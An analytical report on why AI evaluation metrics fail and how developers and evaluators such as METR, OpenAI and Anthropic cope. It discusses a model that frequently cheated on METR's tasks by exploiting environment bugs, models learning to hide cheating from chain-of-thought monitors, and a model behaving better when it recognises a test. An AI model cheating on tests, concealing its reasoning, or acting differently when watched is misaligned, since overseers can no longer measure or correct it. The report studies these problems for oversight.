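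Breaking the rule is sometimes justified, for example if the main test fails and an excluded one offers the only evidence of a serious fault. The exception should be recorded in writing, along with the metric it admits, the decision it applies to, and what the outcome would have been without that metric. One named person should approve it, preferably someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. The structure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could handle such requests. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Because the advisers and the leadership have separate roles, a record could show when the leadership overruled the advisers.

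Permission to use a metric should have an expiry date because a test's faults can appear quickly. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its coding index between May and November 2026. SWE-bench Pro stayed in the index for about a month and DeepSWE for about four. A developer might re-audit a metric at a fixed interval and whenever the developer changes the grader or trains a model on similar material. A ban should not expire, because if nobody renewed it, the metric would return to the decision without anyone having shown that it is sound.

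These organisational measures are proposals. The cases above show which routes the measures would close, but not how reliably staff would follow them under pressure to launch.

### Limiting what repeated testing reveals

Two algorithms have firmer support, but they address a narrower problem. A team that tests many versions of a model on the same questions, and keeps each change that raises the score, gradually fits the model to those questions. This can happen even if the team never sees the answers, because the scores reveal a little about them. The model then scores higher on the test than it would on new questions.

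Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. It needs two sets of questions of the same kind, a public set that the team can use freely and a hidden set, the holdout. It works like this:

1. A program scores each new model on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program reports the public score, so the team learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. The program adds some random noise to the threshold so that the team cannot work out exactly where it lies.
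3. If the difference is larger, the program reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering and the owner has to supply new hidden questions.

Suppose the threshold is about 4 points. A model that scores 71 on the public set and 70 on the hidden set gets its public score, 71. A model that scores 78 and 69 has probably fitted the public questions, so it gets its hidden score with noise added, perhaps 69.6. The team therefore uses up the hidden set only when the public results are misleading.

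Dwork and colleagues proved limits on the resulting error and demonstrated the method on simulated data. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) cites a result that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² questions about a hidden set of n items if each question can depend on earlier answers.

Blum and Hardt avoided this limit by answering fewer questions. They designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. Expressed in terms of scores, where higher is better, the Ladder has three steps:

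1. The organiser sets a margin, such as 1 point, and keeps a record of the team's best published score.
2. If a new entry beats that score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old score again.

If the best score so far is 70, an entry that scores 70.6 still shows as 70, while one that scores 71.4 shows as 71. The team can't learn from small changes, which are mostly luck. As the number of entries, k, grows, the worst-case error grows with the square root of k under the usual method, but only with the cube root of log k under the Ladder. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies the usual method's worst-case error by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.26.

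Blum and Hardt first tested the Ladder by attacking a leaderboard with entries designed to inflate the score. The usual method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They then ran the Ladder on real entries from a Kaggle competition, and its leaderboard did not differ significantly from the original. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the second experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm but does not test whether it protects a real contest.

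The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 tasks and 100 entries, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the published score is within about 42 points of the best true score, even with the most favourable margin. The Ladder may do much better in practice, but a developer with a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified could not rely on the proof.

It also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a team uses. If a company entered 27 private variants under 27 names, the organiser would need about 27 times as much data.

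In a release review, the Ladder would hide the decline that a monitored metric should reveal, because it repeats the old score when a new model is worse. It is better suited to choosing between versions during development. The reusable holdout reports a score for every model until its budget runs out, but it can still miss a decline that is smaller than its threshold and affects only the hidden set.

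Both algorithms also need someone independent to hold the hidden questions, since a team that can run the test itself can ignore the limits. Neither corrects a bias that affects every question, so a grader that rewards flattery will reward it on the hidden set too.

### Keeping the model's reasoning out of rewards

Some metrics are useful only as long as nobody trains a model to score well on them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. A model may write that it will edit a test instead of fixing the program. If the training reward penalises such statements, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing about it.

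A drop in the monitor's count could mean that the model cheats less or that it admits cheating less often. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and admits it in 80 of those, so the monitor flags 80. After training, the monitor flags only 20. The model may now cheat in 25 attempts and still admit it 80% of the time, or it may still cheat in 100 and admit it in only 20. In the second case, the metric has improved by three quarters because the developer has lost most of its ability to detect cheating.

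OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is to keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. The reward then depends on what the model does, not on that reasoning.

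This keeps the metric out of the reward, but staff can still use it to select models. If they compare several checkpoints and keep the one with the fewest flags, they may choose the model that hides its reasoning best, even though no grader ever read the reasoning. The same can happen if a team retrains a model until it falls below a required limit on flags. A register for this metric should therefore forbid using the flag count to choose checkpoints, as well as using it as a reward. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

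A developer can check whether the reasoning is still informative by giving the model tasks on which other evidence, such as a log of edited files, reveals cheating, then calculating how often the reasoning reveals it too. In the example, this share would stay at 80% if the model had become more honest and fall to 20% if it had learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines this property, monitorability, as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company evaluates it during training and again before deployment.

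## Can decision-makers disregard a number they have seen?

A monitor-only rule works only if people can set aside a number they have just read. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI evaluation staff, or anyone else deciding on a release, can ignore a flawed model score they have seen. OpenAI's April 2025 launch didn't test this either, because nobody had told the decision-makers to ignore user ratings. The best evidence comes from courts, which routinely ask judges and jurors to disregard things they have heard.

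### Judges and inadmissible information

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences. The judges read short hypothetical cases and ruled on them alone and anonymously. For each case, a control group got only the admissible facts, while another group also got information they were legally required to disregard, such as a taped conversation between a client and his lawyer.

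The table's last column covers judges who saw the information and either excluded it themselves or were reminded that it was inadmissible. In the search case, the judges instead knew what the police had found and had to decide whether the search had been justified before it began.

| Information to disregard | Outcome | Had not seen it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Median damages | $600,000 | $500,000 |
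| Demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Median damages | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Plaintiff's admission to his lawyer | Ruled for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Median damages | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
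| What a police search found | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession taken after a request for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The information influenced the judges in all but the last two cases, although the result for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. The settlement demands most resemble an evaluation metric because they are numbers. They work as anchors, which are starting points from which people adjust too little when estimating an uncertain quantity. The median understates how far the high demand moved some judges. The average award rose from $808,000 to $2.2 million, and a quarter of the judges who had seen the high demand awarded $3 million or more.

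The last column often leaves out judges who admitted the evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Leaving those judges out doesn't explain the result for the taped conversation. Twelve of the 36 judges who heard about the tape admitted it, and with them included, 28% of the group ruled for the plaintiff, about the same as without them.

### When judges did ignore it

The confession was strong evidence of guilt because it included a detail that the police had not told the suspect. Of the 54 judges who read about it, 53 excluded it and then convicted about as often as judges who had never heard of it.

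Wistrich and colleagues don't know how the judges managed this. They suggest that judges may have felt the confession influencing them and demanded stronger proof to compensate. In the search case, judges may have applied a rule of thumb for a familiar situation, such as refusing to accept a police officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. If so, they did not have to estimate anything, and an anchor had less opportunity to affect their decision. A release reviewer who checks a score against a fixed limit is in a similar position, while one who weighs ten results against each other is closer to a judge setting damages.

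The two successes are also less certain than they look. With about 50 judges in each group, the search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points, so the judges may have been influenced a little. The judges also knew the defendants were fictional, which makes it easier to acquit someone who has confessed.

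In the sentencing case, the guidelines also limited the effect of the forbidden facts. If the judges had formally counted those facts, the range would have been 151 to 188 months. Most refused to count them, so the range was 78 to 97 months, and the facts could affect the sentence only within it. The judges who refused gave sentences about 8 months longer on average than the control group. A release rule with fixed thresholds can similarly confine an excluded metric's influence to cases where the rule leaves room for judgement.

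### Juries told to disregard evidence

A 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes the meta-analysis's description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". When lawyers contested evidence and the judge then admitted it, jurors gave it extra weight, so arguing over a metric may draw attention to it.

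Later experiments support the main finding but show that it depends on the evidence. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, had 1,432 people in the United States judge an ambiguous theft case online. Some heard that the defendant had a criminal record, or that colleagues suspected him of earlier thefts. In five versions of this, the information had no significant effect on verdicts. Others heard about an illegal recording of a phone call in which the defendant admitted the theft. The researchers report odds ratios, which correspond to these conviction rates:

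| What participants heard | Convicted |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 56% |
| The recording, with no instruction | 94% |
| The recording, and an instruction to ignore it | 82% |
| The recording, and an explanation of the constitutional right it violated | 83% |
| The recording, and a warning that ignoring it takes effort | 75% |
| The recording, and a bonus for matching people who had not heard it | 75% |

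The plain instruction removed just under a third of the recording's effect, and the warning about effort removed about half. Each of the last four groups had roughly 88 people, so the differences between the instructions could be due to chance. The researchers recruited the groups in several waves, so the comparison with the first row is not fully randomised. But the gap between 56% and the lowest of the other rates is large.

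The bonus was meant as an especially strong test, paying participants 50 cents to reach the verdict they would have reached without the recording. But it actually rewarded them for matching the majority verdict among people who had not heard the recording. Since 56% of those people had convicted, a participant who predicted the majority correctly would have convicted too. The 75% rate therefore can't show whether people were unable to ignore the recording. The paper, published in a journal in January 2026, is more useful as evidence on the other instructions.

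### Unable or unwilling?

Jurors may use evidence they were told to disregard because they can't help it, or because they think it is true and that ignoring it would be unjust. In a release review, a convincing explanation of a metric's bias may be enough for reviewers who are unwilling to disregard the metric, but it won't be enough for reviewers who are unable to.

Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better with instructions to disregard evidence when the judge gives a reason. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors learned that a wiretap was either illegal or unreliable. Those who heard that it was illegal convicted more often. This is encouraging for known-biased metrics, since developers exclude them for being unreliable.

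But people also use information they know to be false. In *Is justice blind or myopic?*, Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020) played two robbery reports to 71 students in Belgium. In each report, one speaker gave 27 true statements and another gave 7 false ones, and the students knew beforehand which speaker to disbelieve. The false statements made one robber look worse and the other look better, and they still affected the students' judgements. A second study found the same for professional judges. Nobody could have thought it just to punish a man for something he had not done, so unwillingness to disregard the false statements is a poor explanation.

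Memory may explain some of the students' errors, since they heard each report only once and the false statements also affected what they remembered about the cases. A release reviewer can check a written list of excluded metrics, which should prevent errors of memory. It would not prevent anchoring, since the judges in the settlement case were anchored despite having a written reminder.

Sandberg and colleagues tried to improve the instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence by combining four measures: a reason for the exclusion, suspicion about why the prosecution had raised the evidence, a promise at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, and a request for advice to future jurors. In their first experiment, with 322 people, none of the four had a significant effect alone, but the full combination did. In the second, with 624 people, those who got the combination convicted less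 often than those who got only the standard instruction, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049), and the overall comparison of the four groups was not significant. The inadmissible evidence, an old conviction, had not detectably raised the conviction rate, so the second experiment can't show that the combination removes bias.

### Restricted metrics in universities

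Court experiments last minutes. Universities provide cases in which an institution has restricted a metric for years.

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its recent articles receive in a year. A few heavily cited articles usually account for much of the total, so the average is a poor measure of any one article. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, published in 2013, recommends that institutions not use journal-based metrics to judge individual researchers in hiring, promotion or funding decisions.

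McKiernan and colleagues (2019) searched 864 documents on review, promotion and tenure from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. Impact factors, or closely related terms, appeared in the documents of 40% of research-intensive universities and 18% of those that mainly award master's degrees. Of the universities that mentioned them, 87% supported their use in at least one document, 13% expressed caution, and none prohibited it. These figures show that six years after the declaration, a well-known public appeal, many institutions had not written its restriction into their own rules. The sample included universities that had not signed the declaration, so the figures don't measure how often signatories break their promise. The documents also can't show what committee members think when they see a famous journal's name on a CV.

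In 2018, the arbitrator William Kaplan issued a binding ruling that Ryerson University in Toronto could no longer use student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure decisions. He had heard expert evidence that factors unrelated to teaching quality, such as an instructor's gender or accent, affect the ratings. He let the university keep collecting the ratings as a record of students' experience, such as whether an instructor returned assignments promptly.

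This is close to a monitor-only rule and has the same weakness, since members of a promotion committee may know a colleague's ratings from one of the permitted uses. No published study appears to have examined whether committees at Ryerson, now Toronto Metropolitan University, judged teaching differently after the ruling. The case shows that an institution can write such a restriction and keep the metric for other purposes, but it doesn't show that committee members who have seen the ratings disregard them.

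### Hiding the number

If people can't reliably disregard a number, the alternative is to withhold it, or to show it only after they have committed to a decision. Wistrich and colleagues similarly conclude that a judge who has heard the settlement talks should not preside at the trial. Some judges in their study agreed, including one who added a box marked "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it.

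Physicists use a method called blind analysis, in which a program adds a secret random offset to the result. The team chooses its corrections and looks for errors while seeing only the shifted value. Suppose theory predicts 5.0, the data give 5.6 and the offset is 3.1. The team sees 8.7 and can't tell whether a further correction would bring the result closer to the theory. Once the analysis is final, the team removes the offset and publishes the result, whatever it is.

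The evidence for blind analysis in physics is mostly indirect. Henrion and Fischhoff showed in 1986 that physicists' published error bars for constants such as the speed of light were often too narrow to include later, better values. Teams may have stopped looking for errors once their result agreed with earlier ones, but they may also have overlooked errors that blinding would not have revealed.

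A more direct test comes from 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012). On average, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Most of the outcomes required subjective judgement, so the figure is more relevant to expert spot checks than to automatically graded tests. The equivalent of blinding in a spot check is to hide which model is the new one.

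Forensic scientists have developed a form of staged disclosure called sequential unmasking. The examiner first analyses the trace from the crime scene and writes down the findings, and only then sees the suspect's sample. The examiner records any later change to the findings. Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts, who knew that another suspect had accused the man, had concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. One of the 17 agreed, 12 excluded him and 4 found the evidence inconclusive. This suggests that background information can influence experts, but the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, and the study did not test staged disclosure.

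A release review could adopt the same order. Reviewers would record a verdict based on the permitted evidence before seeing the monitored metric, to which the one-way rule would then apply. The metric could still influence them, but there would be a record of every verdict that changed afterwards.

### From the courtroom to a release review

Several conditions in the court studies also occur in release reviews. The evidence is often ambiguous, the excluded information seems relevant, and the people who must ignore it are sometimes the ones who excluded it. More experienced judges were not detectably better at ignoring such information, so senior staff should not assume that their own experience will help them do so.

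Release reviews differ from the court studies in other ways, some of which may make a biased metric easier to disregard. Reviewers may know which way a metric is biased, which helps them discount it, and they can discuss the decision for days instead of answering a questionnaire alone. But a developer's staff may want the launch to go ahead, whereas judges have no stake in the verdict. The court studies can't show which of these differences matters most.

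A developer could test whether its own staff can disregard an excluded metric. It could give reviewers the files from a past release under a false name, randomly include a high value, a low value or no value for that metric, and compare the verdicts. With around 50 reviewers in each group, the experiment would probably detect an influence as large as that of the taped conversation, but it could easily miss a shift of 10 percentage points.

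## What do evaluators rely on once a metric is ruled out?

Evaluators who stop trusting a metric still have to answer the question it was meant to answer. In 2026, METR could not get a usable result from its main measure of AI capability for a new OpenAI model, and Anthropic found that a new model was too capable for most of its tests of research ability. To judge whether the model was dangerous, each turned to other evidence that had its own weaknesses.

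### The 50% time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a person needs, not the time the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

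For a strong model, the horizon estimate depends mostly on the longest tasks. If the model solves nearly every task that takes a person under four hours, those shorter tasks show only that its horizon is longer than four hours.

### Three results for one model

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026, before the model's release. It detected more frequent cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it also calculated the result two other ways.

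| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An example shows why the treatment matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two long tasks. On task A, it succeeds honestly in three attempts, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. On task B, it cheats in all ten.

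| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on task A | Success rate on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 30% | 0% |
| Attempt dropped | 50% | No data |
| Counts as success | 70% | 100% |

Dropping the cheating attempts removes task B altogether. METR lost several informative long tasks this way, so it had little evidence left of where the model's success rate falls to 50%. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

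Each treatment depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which understates its ability if it cheated only because that was easier. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability. Dropping the attempts also overstates its ability if the model cheats mainly when it would otherwise fail. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a correction based on one set of instructions may not apply to another.

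METR published all three results and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. Its standard method gave 11.3 hours, which Transformer notes would have put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Publishing only that figure would have risked understating the model's capability, since the standard method is the most likely of the three to do so. In a test for dangerous capability, understatement is a more serious error than overstatement.

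### What METR used instead

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

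The other scores may have the same flaw, depending on how OpenAI treated cheating, which METR does not explain in its summary. If OpenAI counted undetected cheating as success, the scores were too high, and a model that still looked no better than its rivals probably was no better. If OpenAI counted cheating as failure, the scores may have been too low, for the same reason as the 11.3-hour figure. In either case, a saturated benchmark can't show that one model is far ahead of the others.

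The trend has a different weakness, because it contains no information about GPT-5.6 Sol. It comes from earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating could not distort it, but it predicts an ordinary improvement even for a model that has made an exceptional leap. Evaluators test models before release partly to catch such leaps.

METR's argument also assumes that the best existing models are below the threshold. If they are well below it, fairly rough evidence that a new model is similar to them is enough to conclude that the new model is below it too. That evidence is no longer enough once existing models are close to the threshold, because an ordinary improvement could put the new model over it.

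### How independent was the judgement?

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

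Excluding the time horizon made METR more dependent on the developer of the model it was assessing, because METR had produced the time horizon itself and the other scores came from the developer. An evaluator in this position could ask to rerun a few of the developer's benchmarks, choosing which ones after the developer has submitted its scores.

METR's arrangements with AI companies vary. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report includes a statement that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. With such a statement, readers at least know whether something important is missing from the published argument.

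### Anthropic's saturated tests

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could completely replace a junior researcher working remotely for the company, which would cross a threshold in its policy. Anthropic used automated research tasks to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the whole job. But passing them doesn't show that a model can do the job, because they leave out much of it, such as planning a project over several weeks.

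Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model made one program run 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic had equated with about 40 hours of expert work. The best speed-up with the standard scaffold was only 190-fold, so a team that tried only that scaffold would have underestimated the model. Anthropic said its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold.

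The model scored just under a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the limit was 22.5. This is less reassuring because the benchmark's tests have a history of rejecting correct solutions. If they wrongly rejected the model's fixes on two of the 45 tasks, its true average was over the limit.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic based its decision mainly on an internal survey. It asked 16 technical employees whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

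Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It concluded that each of the five had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's headline result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Following up on only the worrying answers can make the result more reassuring, but never less. If one in five of the other eleven respondents had also misunderstood the question, contacting them might have added about two worrying answers. OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar limitation because it examined only tasks that a model had failed to solve consistently.

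Anthropic had not set a limit in advance. It said it would "broadly expect" a model over the threshold to receive many positive answers across most or all of its research areas. That is a high bar for an alarm, because if even a quarter of a company's researchers thought a model could replace a junior colleague, there would be a substantial chance that they were right. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random, zero positive answers would be compatible with about 17% of staff holding that view.

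Anthropic believes measuring a model's effect on real research could be cheaper and ultimately more accurate than building a fixed set of tasks. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people need experience with a model to judge it well. It also called this case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

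Anthropic also made its safeguards depend less on whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. A model that had crossed it would have needed a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. Anthropic promised to publish such a report anyway. An error in the survey would therefore have affected the safeguards less than the weakness of the evidence might suggest.

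### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low, and the survey was its main evidence that the model was not capable enough. METR began reviewing this part of the report in March and sent Anthropic two versions of its review in April, one of the report as it stood and another that allowed for expected corrections.

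METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the updated version, identifies several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance had to give the same answer as one who saw almost none.
- The survey's introduction said that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and a table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought that this could lead employees to understate what the model could do.
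- METR's trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately.
- AI might greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for example if it ran every experiment while people chose the direction.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, without a full argument that automation would come to AI research first.

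METR considered the follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) lists this as a significant issue in the summary of its original review. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. METR dropped the issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

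METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field.

That silence is stronger evidence if somebody was likely to notice and report such a development. Suppose METR had started with a 10% suspicion. If there was an 80% chance that a real development would have been credibly reported within those months, the silence would lower the suspicion to about 2%. If the chance was 30%, the suspicion would fall only to about 7%. Nobody has this evidence when deciding on a release, because it accumulates only after people start using the model.

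METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or a free choice of percentage, all of which would take little effort. It also suggested tracking figures such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of algorithms, which might reveal acceleration earlier. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

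### From survey to qualitative judgement

Anthropic's next survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it released only to selected partners. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that it did not follow up on any of the 18 answers, although it suspected that doing so would have reduced the number of worrying ones.

| Answer | Opus 4.6, at first | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview |
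|---|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Could be one within three months | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither of these | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without follow-up, five of 16 employees gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview. The survey therefore hardly distinguished the two models, even though Mythos Preview was considerably stronger on Anthropic's other tests.

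By then, Anthropic had changed its threshold. The new threshold would be met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if AI sped up progress dramatically, for example by doubling it. Mythos Preview outperformed top human performers on all the old automated tasks, and Anthropic did not use those tasks for its decision. The main reason it gave for its decision was a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. The system card illustrates that judgement with examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Such examples show that the model has weaknesses, but not how common they are or whether they would prevent it from speeding up research.

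Anthropic also introduced a trend measure, which combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score and compares the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. Recent improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the recent period began. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score was uncertain, but the trend was a warning sign.

Anthropic investigated the acceleration, as the one-way rule for monitored metrics would require, and concluded that AI had not caused it. The people behind the main advances had said in interviews that AI gave them no significant help. These interviews were Anthropic's most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information. It also argued that any acceleration so far must have come from earlier models,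 not from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

### What does a fourfold productivity gain mean?

Redwood Research's main criticism concerns another survey result, in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic took this seriously but estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

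The estimate could mean that staff would need four times as long to do their current work without AI. That might include low-value tasks that they take on only because AI makes them easy. A stronger meaning is that the company would get as much done if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration and gives a rough model of its effect, with computing power unchanged:

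speed of overall progress = 2/3 × (labour acceleration)^0.55 + 1/3

The two-thirds is the share of AI progress that comes from better methods, while the rest comes from larger training runs. The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research prefers an exponent of 0.55 but finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the answer depends on which exponent is used.

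| Exponent | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 |

Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling progress would take an acceleration by a factor of about 40, which is well above the range. Either Anthropic uses a very different model of progress or its survey measured something weaker than serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research suspects that the true acceleration was only a factor of about 1.55, in which case the AI model was not close to the threshold. But with an exponent of 0.7, the survey result taken literally would have put the AI model over the threshold.

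Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact survey question and to ask people who understand the different meanings of productivity, even if this makes the sample less representative. METR instead asked for a larger sample. A developer could do both by surveying many employees and then interviewing a smaller group in depth, chosen regardless of their survey answers.

### Anthropic's later assessments

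Anthropic again judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below the company's human engineers in AI research and that the model's capabilities were on the expected trend. Anthropic said METR's testing was consistent with this. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, it continued to rate the risk from automated AI research as low, for much the same reason.

Outside review of this judgement remains partly optional. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not.

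Anthropic has also introduced an index of how much of its AI research is automated, with ratings supplied by its own models. The index therefore relies on AI judges that may favour their own family of models or misread who contributed what. Contributions are easy to misjudge. In the first weeks of internal use, several employees credited Mythos Preview with major research advances, but when Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what they had first thought. Anthropic could measure the index's bias by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

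### When a model recognises the test

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves well, for example whether it refuses to deceive users. If the model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use. Discarding every score from a model that suspects a test might leave developers with few scores, so they try to estimate the bias instead.

Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 by changing the model's internal activity. Researchers gave it pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and recorded how its internal activity differed between the two. They then suppressed this pattern during alignment tests. As a control, they suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving.

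When one of the four test-related patterns was suppressed, the model less often mentioned that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with misuse and harmful instructions. The other three patterns and the controls had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in separate tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime.

This suggests that the ordinary scores make Opus 4.6 look somewhat too safe, at least as regards misuse. There are two complications:

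- Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then also suspect a test in real cases of misuse, and suppressing the suspicion would make it look worse than it is.
- The suppression was incomplete. Using another AI tool to interpret the model's internal activity during the blackmail test, Anthropic still found frequent signs that the model suspected a test. If the remaining suspicion also improved its behaviour, the true bias is larger than the estimate.

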